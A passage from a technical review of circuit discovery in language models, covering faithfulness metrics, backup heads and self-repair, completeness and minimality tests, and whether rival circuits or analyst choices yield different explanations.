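Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since averaging several methods did best on CPR and keeping only stable edges did best on CMD. The averaging team submitted results for only three of the eleven combinations, so the method's lead may not hold on larger models. The path method came close to the best in GPT-2 small but did little better than chance in Qwen.

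Some of the reported gains are also smaller than they look. The older methods' figures in the competition's tables match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, where EAP-IG has CPRs of 1.85 and 1.63. Compared with EAP-IG's private-set results, the stable-edge method shows no gain in CPR on either of these models, though it does on Llama (2.39 against 2.04). EAP-IG's CMD on IOI already left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice task has only 50 test questions, so small differences on it could be due to chance.

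The poor result for exact patching in Qwen is surprising, since exact patching measures what EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow. Like the faster methods, it also assesses edges one at a time, whereas evaluating a circuit involves removing thousands together. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe one way this goes wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Blocking either token shifts the attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, so both seem unimportant, but blocking both removes the information.

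Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to carry out a known IOI circuit, so they could check each method's ranking of edges against the truth. They measured the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. EAP-IG, the best method overall, scored 0.71, and plain EAP scored 0.73. A slower variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs had the highest score, 0.81. Exact patching got 0.28, which is worse than the 0.44 for random scores. This is only one artificial model, but in it the methods that find the most faithful circuits were not the best at picking out the true edges.

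### Should a metric reward finding harmful parts?

Edin and colleagues developed a method that estimates the effect of disturbing several attention scores together. Its average CPR was 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG, but its CMD was about the same. They object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying components that hinder the task. The circuits for CMD include edges with large scores of either sign, so a method that scores harmful edges accurately will add them early. This lowers the circuit's performance and moves it further from 1.

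In the earlier example, the model's helpful parts add 6.0 to the logit difference and its inhibitory parts subtract 2.5. A small circuit with half the helpful parts and all the inhibitory ones scores 0.5/3.5, or 14 per cent. Leaving out the inhibitory parts raises this to 86 per cent, so CMD favours the method that missed them. But once the circuits include all the helpful parts, the one with the inhibitory parts scores 100 per cent and the one without them scores 171 per cent. The objection holds for small circuits but not for larger ones, which make up most of the area that CMD measures.

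Mueller and colleagues keep CPR for finding helpful parts of the model and CMD for fully describing what the model does, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is the relevant metric for judging a claim that a circuit reproduces the model, since circuits with a CPR of 3.20 behave very differently from the model.

*Slaying the Hydra* shows how widely CPR and CMD can disagree. It compares node circuits found by its own method and by an existing method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 against 0.24 for the new method.

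### Circuits of single neurons

Using smaller units can make a circuit far smaller without lowering its faithfulness score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* studied verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, using four sentence types with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs each. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on faithfulness and on a second test, in which the researchers ablated the circuit itself to check that performance collapsed.

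The alternatives to neurons were the numbers in each MLP layer's output and the sparse features produced by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles. The layer then mixes the neurons to produce its output. Circuits made from these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons to do as well.

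Many researchers trained autoencoders because they assumed that neurons were too entangled to make compact circuits. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits, but the gap closed when the team switched to RelP, a scoring method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when computing gradients. The team used RelP only for ranking and tested the finished circuits on the unmodified model. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly and leaves an error term that no feature explains.

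The circuit is complex despite its small number of neurons. When the team started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them instead, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80 per cent. In a separate study of how the model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's answer as expected, but the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

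## Checking whether the model depends on the circuit

A model may not rely on a circuit, even if the circuit is small and has a near-perfect faithfulness score. To test this, researchers have to remove all or part of the circuit and leave the rest of the model running.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that has two identical, separate routes to the answer and combines them with an OR, so either route is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does. Route 1 alone scores 3.5/3.5, or 100 per cent, and so does route 2. But if a researcher removes route 1 from the model, route 2 still produces 3.5, so route 1's perfect score doesn't show that the model depends on it.

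A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour alone, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. If a model has two routes that can each produce the behaviour, each route is sufficient, but only the pair is also necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a complete circuit, meaning one that contains every part that affects the behaviour, would have both properties, and suggests testing for them as weaker alternatives to completeness.

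### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has something like a second route to the right name. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated their search on the ablated model and found other heads supplying the right name. They classed eight of these as backup name movers because each had an effect above 2 per cent and didn't already belong to another class. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, but the rest vary, and one mainly favours the wrong name. After the ablation, the negative name movers also did less to lower the logit difference, and one began to raise it.

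*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal with a different set-up, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 per cent. The backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise caused the recovery, the researchers froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

Other researchers have found self-repair well beyond this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that during factual recall, when one attention layer is ablated, another increases its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They compared how much each head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the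 logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern on average, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30 per cent of the repair. It can't explain most of the IOI backups' growth in importance, however, because they kept about 80 per cent of that growth when *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the divisor fixed.

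### Completeness

To catch missing backups, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to agree even after both lose the same parts:

**incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|**

F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and K is any set of heads in the circuit. Incompleteness is the absolute difference between F for the circuit and F for the model after K is removed from both. A circuit is complete if its incompleteness is small for every possible K. In the two-route example, let C and K both be route 1. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, so its F is 0, but the model still has route 2 and its F is 3.5. The incompleteness is therefore 3.5.

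The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues therefore chose K in three ways:

- They drew ten sets at random.
- They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built sets by a greedy search, which adds one head at a time and is meant to make the discrepancy as large as possible.

The random and class-by-class removals gave small discrepancies, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found discrepancies of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence.) One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix heads from several classes, Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

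According to the paper's text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but in the pseudocode it picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference. Anyone repeating the search needs to choose between the two. The search also considers only ten randomly chosen heads at each step, so 3.09 may not be the worst case.

Later papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the entire circuit from the model and measures how much the output changes. This needs only one removal, but it can't show whether the circuit and the model respond alike when only some of their parts are removed.

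### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit with only 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate-token heads. It has no backup or negative name movers.

The paper defines faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, so lower is better, unlike scores where 1 is perfect. The circuit with half the heads has a reported gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it is more faithful by this measure. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 97 or 103 per cent of the model's performance, depending on its direction, while the full circuit reaches 87 per cent.

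The naive circuit leaves out two heads that work against the right answer and eight backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing. The name movers are present in an ordinary faithfulness test, so the backups have little chance to improve the score. A researcher who chose between the two circuits by score alone would pick the naive one.

The completeness tests give a different ranking under the milder removals. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes, the full model did much better than the naive circuit. One would expect this after removing the name movers, since the model has backups and the naive circuit doesn't. The full circuit is therefore a better account of the model under these removals. But the greedy search found similarly large discrepancies for both circuits, so the full circuit has no clear advantage under the hardest removals.

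### Minimality

A circuit could pass every completeness test by including the whole model, so Wang and colleagues also ask whether each head v in the circuit is needed. Simply removing v isn't enough, because a backup may hide its effect. They first remove some other set K and then measure the difference v makes:

**minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|**

The circuit is minimal if every head has some K that gives it a high score. In the two-route example, removing part of route 1 from the complete circuit changes nothing. But once route 2 is removed as K, removing the same part lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0, so the part is needed.

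For every head in the IOI circuit, there was some set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. This threshold is low. Removing either of two backup heads, after all the other name movers and the negative heads, lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the change. One name mover passed because removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

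Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They added random paths to a circuit, measured how much removing an edge from one of those paths mattered, and required the circuit's own edges to matter more. The IOI and greater-than circuits both failed. The researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and 50 per cent of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. However, they removed edges without first removing their substitutes, so some of the edges that seemed unnecessary may belong to backups.

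### Why testing parts one at a time misses backups

Most discovery methods measure or estimate the effect of corrupting one part at a time. The alternative is to restore one part in a corrupted run. The table shows the result of each test for two parts that together produce a logit difference of 3.5.

| How the parts combine | Corrupt one part | Restore one part | Corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|
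| OR: either is enough | Falls by 0 | Rises by 3.5 | Falls by 3.5 |
| AND: both are needed | Falls by 3.5 | Rises by 0 | Falls by 3.5 |
| Sum: each adds half | Falls by 1.75 | Rises by 1.75 | Falls by 3.5 |

Corrupting two components one at a time makes both look useless if either alone is enough (an OR), and restoring them one at a time makes both look useless if both are needed (an AND). Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two measurements an interaction effect, which is the part of a component's apparent importance that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

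Researchers ranked all the attention heads for several tasks, first by corrupting heads one at a time and then by restoring them one at a time. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Backup name movers look unimportant in the corruption ranking, while duplicate-token and previous-token heads look unimportant in the restoration ranking because they depend on other heads.

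Chen and colleagues combined the two tests. They modified three discovery methods to score edges by both corrupting and restoring them, then compared the resulting circuits with those from the original methods. They used three tasks in GPT-2 small and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The circuits from the modified methods were about as faithful as the originals, but removing them did more damage. In the IOI circuit, the edges that behaved like an OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads back each other up.

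Their analysis also shows why researchers shouldn't replace the faithfulness test with a removal test. Removing one input breaks an AND, so a circuit containing only that input can look necessary even though it can't do the task on its own.

### Finding backups by removing parts together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for backups directly. The researcher supplies the set of primary components S, and the method scores every other component u by how much more it matters once S is gone:

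**score of u = (effect of removing u after S is removed) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)**

The effect is how much the model's output probabilities change, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. A component that always matters scores near zero, and a dormant backup scores high.

When S was the three name movers of GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1 per cent of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model did so 66.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then set S to other groups of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The first method's score fell to about 40 per cent, which is good evidence that it responds to the particular heads removed and not just to damage in general.

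They also checked whether adding the heads they found makes the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the drops in logit difference. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 0.24 for the circuit without backups plus their top eight heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Choosing heads by a simpler ranking, based on each head's effect after the name movers are removed, gave a gap of 0.18, but removing those heads affected the model quite differently from removing the known backups. So a small gap on this test alone doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads.

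The evidence from other settings is weaker. In eight other models, the heads that the method selected completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads, but they outperformed the next-best induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five. For four kinds of head, the method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a good primary set to start from.

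The discovery method in *Slaying the Hydra*, JuntaLearner, repeatedly removes sets of heads together to learn which sets do the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold later heads at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. For IOI, removing each group of heads and letting the rest respond made the backups seem more important than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Blocking the compensation reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

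A cruder check is to delete a finished circuit from the graph and run the discovery method again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this with its circuits in four models, and the new circuits had near-zero faithfulness. The paper acknowledges that a backup might be too spread out for the method to find, or might appear only with other prompts or another metric. The deletion may also remove parts that every route needs. If both routes in the OR example started from the same early layer, deleting that layer along with route 1 would also disable route 2.

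### Removing the whole circuit

*Slaying the Hydra* reports necessity as a "kill" score, on the same scale as faithfulness:

**kill = (m(full model) − m(model without the circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))**

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.3 for the empty circuit, and 2.7 for the model with the circuit removed. The kill score is (3.5 − 2.7)/(3.5 − 0.3), or 25 per cent, so the model keeps most of its performance without the circuit. In the OR example, Route 1 has a faithfulness score of 100 per cent and a kill score of 0.

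Scores can exceed 100 per cent here too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the IOI logit difference fell by 3.68. When they ablated only the circuit's 26 heads, it fell by roughly 4.7, a kill score of nearly 130 per cent. With every head ablated, the model should favour neither name, so the larger fall means that the heads outside the circuit favour the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

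Shi and colleagues had found the same pattern in the IOI and greater-than circuits when they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by. For all four circuits they tested from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The IOI circuit still failed their strictest removal test, which checks whether the damaged model's performance on individual prompts is unrelated to the intact model's.

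### Does removal harm other tasks?

If a circuit is described as the mechanism for one task, removing it should mostly harm that task. *Slaying the Hydra* measures this with a "net" score, which is the kill score on the circuit's own task minus the average kill score on other tasks. A kill score above 100 per cent on the circuit's own task counts as 100, and a negative kill score on another task counts as 0. A circuit with a kill score of 90 per cent on its own task and an average of 20 on the others has a net score of 70.

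The researchers compared circuits of attention heads for IOI, verb agreement, addition, repeated text and entity tracking in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over models, tasks and circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. Circuits found by the MAttr method often outperform the full model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
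| Exact removal of one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

MAttr almost ties on faithfulness but does clearly worse on the removal measures. In Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods' kill scores on four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing those circuits damaged other tasks more than their own. JuntaLearner's average lead over removing heads one at a time is negligible. Choosing its settings separately for each task raises its net score to 0.54, but the researchers used the same scores to choose those settings. Its clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact removal.

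*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested specificity on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and another from single MLP neurons.

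They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they removed random sets of components with the same number of each kind. In most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than the control did, so the circuits passed an ordinary necessity test. They next compared each task's circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks.

| Units and discovery method | Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed |
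|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 points |

When EAP-IG was used to find circuits of heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. The circuits share many components, mostly MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The shared MLP layers probably also explain why the head-only circuits in *Slaying the Hydra* look more specific, though the two studies use different measures.

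The researchers also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared parts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Circuits of neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a circuit of heads and MLP layers, which describes the whole task but is also used for other tasks, and a circuit of neurons, which is specific to the task but misses most of what happens on a given prompt.

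### Which removal tests to run

The cheapest tests can expose large problems, so it makes sense to run them before any search.

1. **Remove the whole circuit.** Use at least two kinds of replacement activation, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size and composition. If performance survives, other parts of the model can do the task. If the random sets do as much damage, the drop says little about the circuit.
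2. **Measure the same removal on other tasks.** Include some that are unrelated and some that are similar. If they suffer as much as the circuit's own task, the circuit consists largely of general machinery.
3. **Remove one functional group at a time from both the circuit and the model.** If the circuit collapses and the model doesn't, a backup is missing. If the model suffers much more than the circuit, the replacement activations may be doing some of the circuit's work.
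4. **Look for the backup.** Rank the remaining components by how much their importance grows after the removal, and freeze the best candidates at their normal outputs. If performance then falls, they were compensating. Add them to the circuit and repeat the third test on new prompts.
5. **Search for the worst set.** A large discrepancy between circuit and model shows that the circuit is incomplete, even if every earlier test looked fine. The largest discrepancy belongs next to the faithfulness score, along with the number of searches behind it.
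6. **Check that each part is needed.** This comes last because adding backups makes the circuit larger. Remove a part's likely substitutes before removing the part itself. If it still makes no more difference than a randomly added part, it can probably go.

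## Checking for rival circuits with equal or better scores

A high faithfulness score shows that one circuit works, but other circuits may work as well or better. In the two-route example, either route alone scores 100 per cent, so the score is no reason to call either one "the" circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model non-unique on a task if two different circuits both stay within a chosen error of the full model. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits also have a small overlap, which is the share of their combined edges that belong to both. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 20 in common, have 180 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 20/180, or 11 per cent.

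### How many circuits can be perfect

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, since even GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible sets of edges. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of these networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

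They then asked what each circuit computes. For every neuron, they listed the logic gates (such as AND or OR) that fitted its activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations are swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

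When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the final block is small enough to search and has 3,209 perfect circuits. If the rest of the network has at least one perfect circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

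These counts overstate the number of separate mechanisms. Adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and a circuit counts as perfect if its answers are right, even if its raw output differs from the network's. But the many conflicting readings show that zero error doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why. They also accept that having a single explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

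### Why the smallest circuit may be the wrong one

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always break a tie. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, more than one explanation remained after applying this rule. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

The current version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that the rule of preferring the smallest circuit can fail even in a version of the two-route example, in which parts A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1 and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuits containing only A, only B, and both parts all match the model perfectly. The two smallest circuits, A and B, are tied, and no rule that treats the two parts alike can break the tie. The rule also rejects the circuit with both parts, which describes the model most accurately.

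An intervention inside the model can distinguish the three circuits. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The model outputs 1, but the circuit of B alone still outputs 0 because it doesn't contain A. If the researcher sets B to 1 instead, the model again outputs 1, but the circuit of A alone outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts matches the model every time.

Each added intervention is another test, so it can only shrink the set of circuits that match the model exactly. The two routes in this example are known in advance, but in a large network it is hard to choose interventions because the researcher has to discover which ones would tell the candidates apart. Swapping activations between inputs, a natural choice, still left Méloux and colleagues with two algorithms for XOR. When a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole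 set of tied circuits.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A faithfulness score can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. For *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, researchers compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model. They measured each circuit in two ways:

- **Validation score:** the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, averaged over 100 prompts.
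- **Held-out agreement:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. (For greater-than, they counted valid years instead.)

They call a pair misranked if the validation score favours the circuit with the lower held-out agreement.

The circuits came from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, docstrings and completing acronyms. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task on different samples of prompts, then compared circuits from the same method. The table gives the share of pairs that the validation score misranked and the average loss of held-out agreement in those pairs, in percentage points.

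| Method | Validation by resampling | By averages | By zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Picking at random would choose the worse circuit about half the time, so the score is informative but far from dependable. But the losses under resampling are small. One point of agreement is one prompt in 100, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. Others may occur because KL divergence changes with any shift in probability, while agreement changes only when the top answer does.

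Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. The researchers also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference, and in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher. The gap between the two circuits was five points or more in only 144 of those cases, under 1 per cent of all comparisons.

Losses were larger when the researchers made their own circuits by swapping some of a published circuit's components for others outside it. With the greater-than circuit, resampling misranked 4.4 per cent of the pairs, while zero ablation misranked 53.4 per cent, with an average loss of 26 points.

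#### Context distortion

The researchers blame context distortion, their term for the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive during the test. Suppose the heads a model really uses depend on a steady signal from elsewhere that sets how strongly they respond. Replacing that signal weakens their response. A rival circuit that doesn't need the signal keeps its full strength and scores higher, even if the model seldom relies on it.

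To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and left the other replacements in place. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, then checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the circuit with the higher agreement the better score.

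The best evidence for context distortion comes from 60 pairs in which restoring very few connections, typically 17 into a single component, was enough to correct the ranking. Some of the other selections restored 80 per cent of the available groups of connections, which makes both circuits run much more like the full model and reveals little about why the ranking was wrong. The result of 96 out of 100 is also less impressive if the same search would often overturn a correct ranking.

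Resampling didn't prevent the problem, since restoration corrected the ranking of 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. An activation that is normal on one prompt can still disrupt a circuit running on another. The researchers don't propose restoration as a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

#### What held-out agreement can't show

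The researchers also measured held-out agreement under resampling, so the "better" circuit in each pair is only better in another altered context. This makes the table's columns hard to compare, because a validation score based on resampling has a built-in advantage at predicting a result that also comes from resampling.

High agreement doesn't show that a circuit is the true mechanism either. The study included ten small artificial models with known mechanisms. In nine of them, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model more often, on average, than the circuit for the known mechanism did. In the tenth, both reached 100 per cent.

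The study shows that two reasonable tests often rank the same circuits differently, so a small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence for preferring one circuit to another of the same size.

### Do different circuits compute the same thing?

Many circuits with similar scores are less worrying if they are all versions of one mechanism. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether they are.

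*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words and a sixth, followed by ten other words and the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each model and word source, which gave 75 circuits. The average overlap between circuits from the same model ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest.

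These structural differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands. Edges found in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. To check their methods, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the same procedure found circuits that worked differently.

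The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were correct on 92 per cent of the prompts with common words, but circuits found on common words were correct on only 72 per cent of the prompts with rarer words. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, which may explain the difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit if they chose different but defensible settings. The question matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach decisions. Mahale tested the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of discovery objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt template and prompt sample. Only 7,561 combinations yielded a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits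 was 4 per cent.

Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts. They matched on 60 per cent of prompts, which is hardly more than chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a single number:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here it was 0.015.

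| | Pythia study | GPT-2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | The whole analysis, including the prompts |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Overlap | 0.37 to 0.79 (averages) | 0.04 (median) |
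| Test of function | Accuracy on other words, swapped activations | Success and failure on the same prompts |

#### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in overlap comes from differences in circuit size. A third of Mahale's circuits have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18 per cent of all pairs consist of one circuit of each size.

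Many of the small circuits also fail at the task. At the smallest sizes, accuracy was about 51 per cent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits that give random answers will agree only by chance, so their low kappa doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

The way the study discarded settings helps to explain how such circuits got in. Its rule for accepting a circuit depended on the metric:

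| Metric | Settings that yielded no circuit |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 78% |
| Logit difference | 68% |
| KL divergence | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness (how much damage its removal does) | 0.3% |

As a result, 52 per cent of the surviving circuits were ones the analysis had chosen because removing them does damage. A circuit can meet that criterion without being able to do the task alone, so most of the pool never had to pass a faithfulness test.

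The discovery methods also differ. Mahale used EAP and related gradient-based methods, while the Pythia researchers preferred ACDC. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15 per cent. Circuits from the two kinds of method overlapped by 28 to 60 per cent, so changing the method lowers the overlap, but not to anywhere near 4 per cent.

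Size and poor performance can't fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 even for the large circuits that were right about 95 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, however, kappa depends mostly on whether two circuits make the same rare mistakes, since they will agree on about 90 per cent of prompts by chance. Two circuits could use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts, perhaps because their replacement activations differ, and both would do well on the Pythia study's accuracy tests. Mahale also doesn't say whether circuits found with different prompt samples were tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, comparing them prompt by prompt means little.

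The two studies also used different models and tasks. IOI has known backup heads, so it may offer more separate routes to the answer than copying does. Mahale has registered a repeat of the study on Pythia-160m, which will show whether the instability is specific to GPT-2 small. The repeat will keep the IOI task and nearly all the same settings, so the other differences between the two studies will remain.

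Mahale's most persuasive result comes from comparing circuits of the same size. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file, naming the part of the model that matters most. Of the two most common statements in the whole study, one named the early layers and the other the late layers. Among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still produced statements that differed on whether the early, middle or late layers matter most, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The choice of analysis can therefore change the explanation even when the circuits are the same size.

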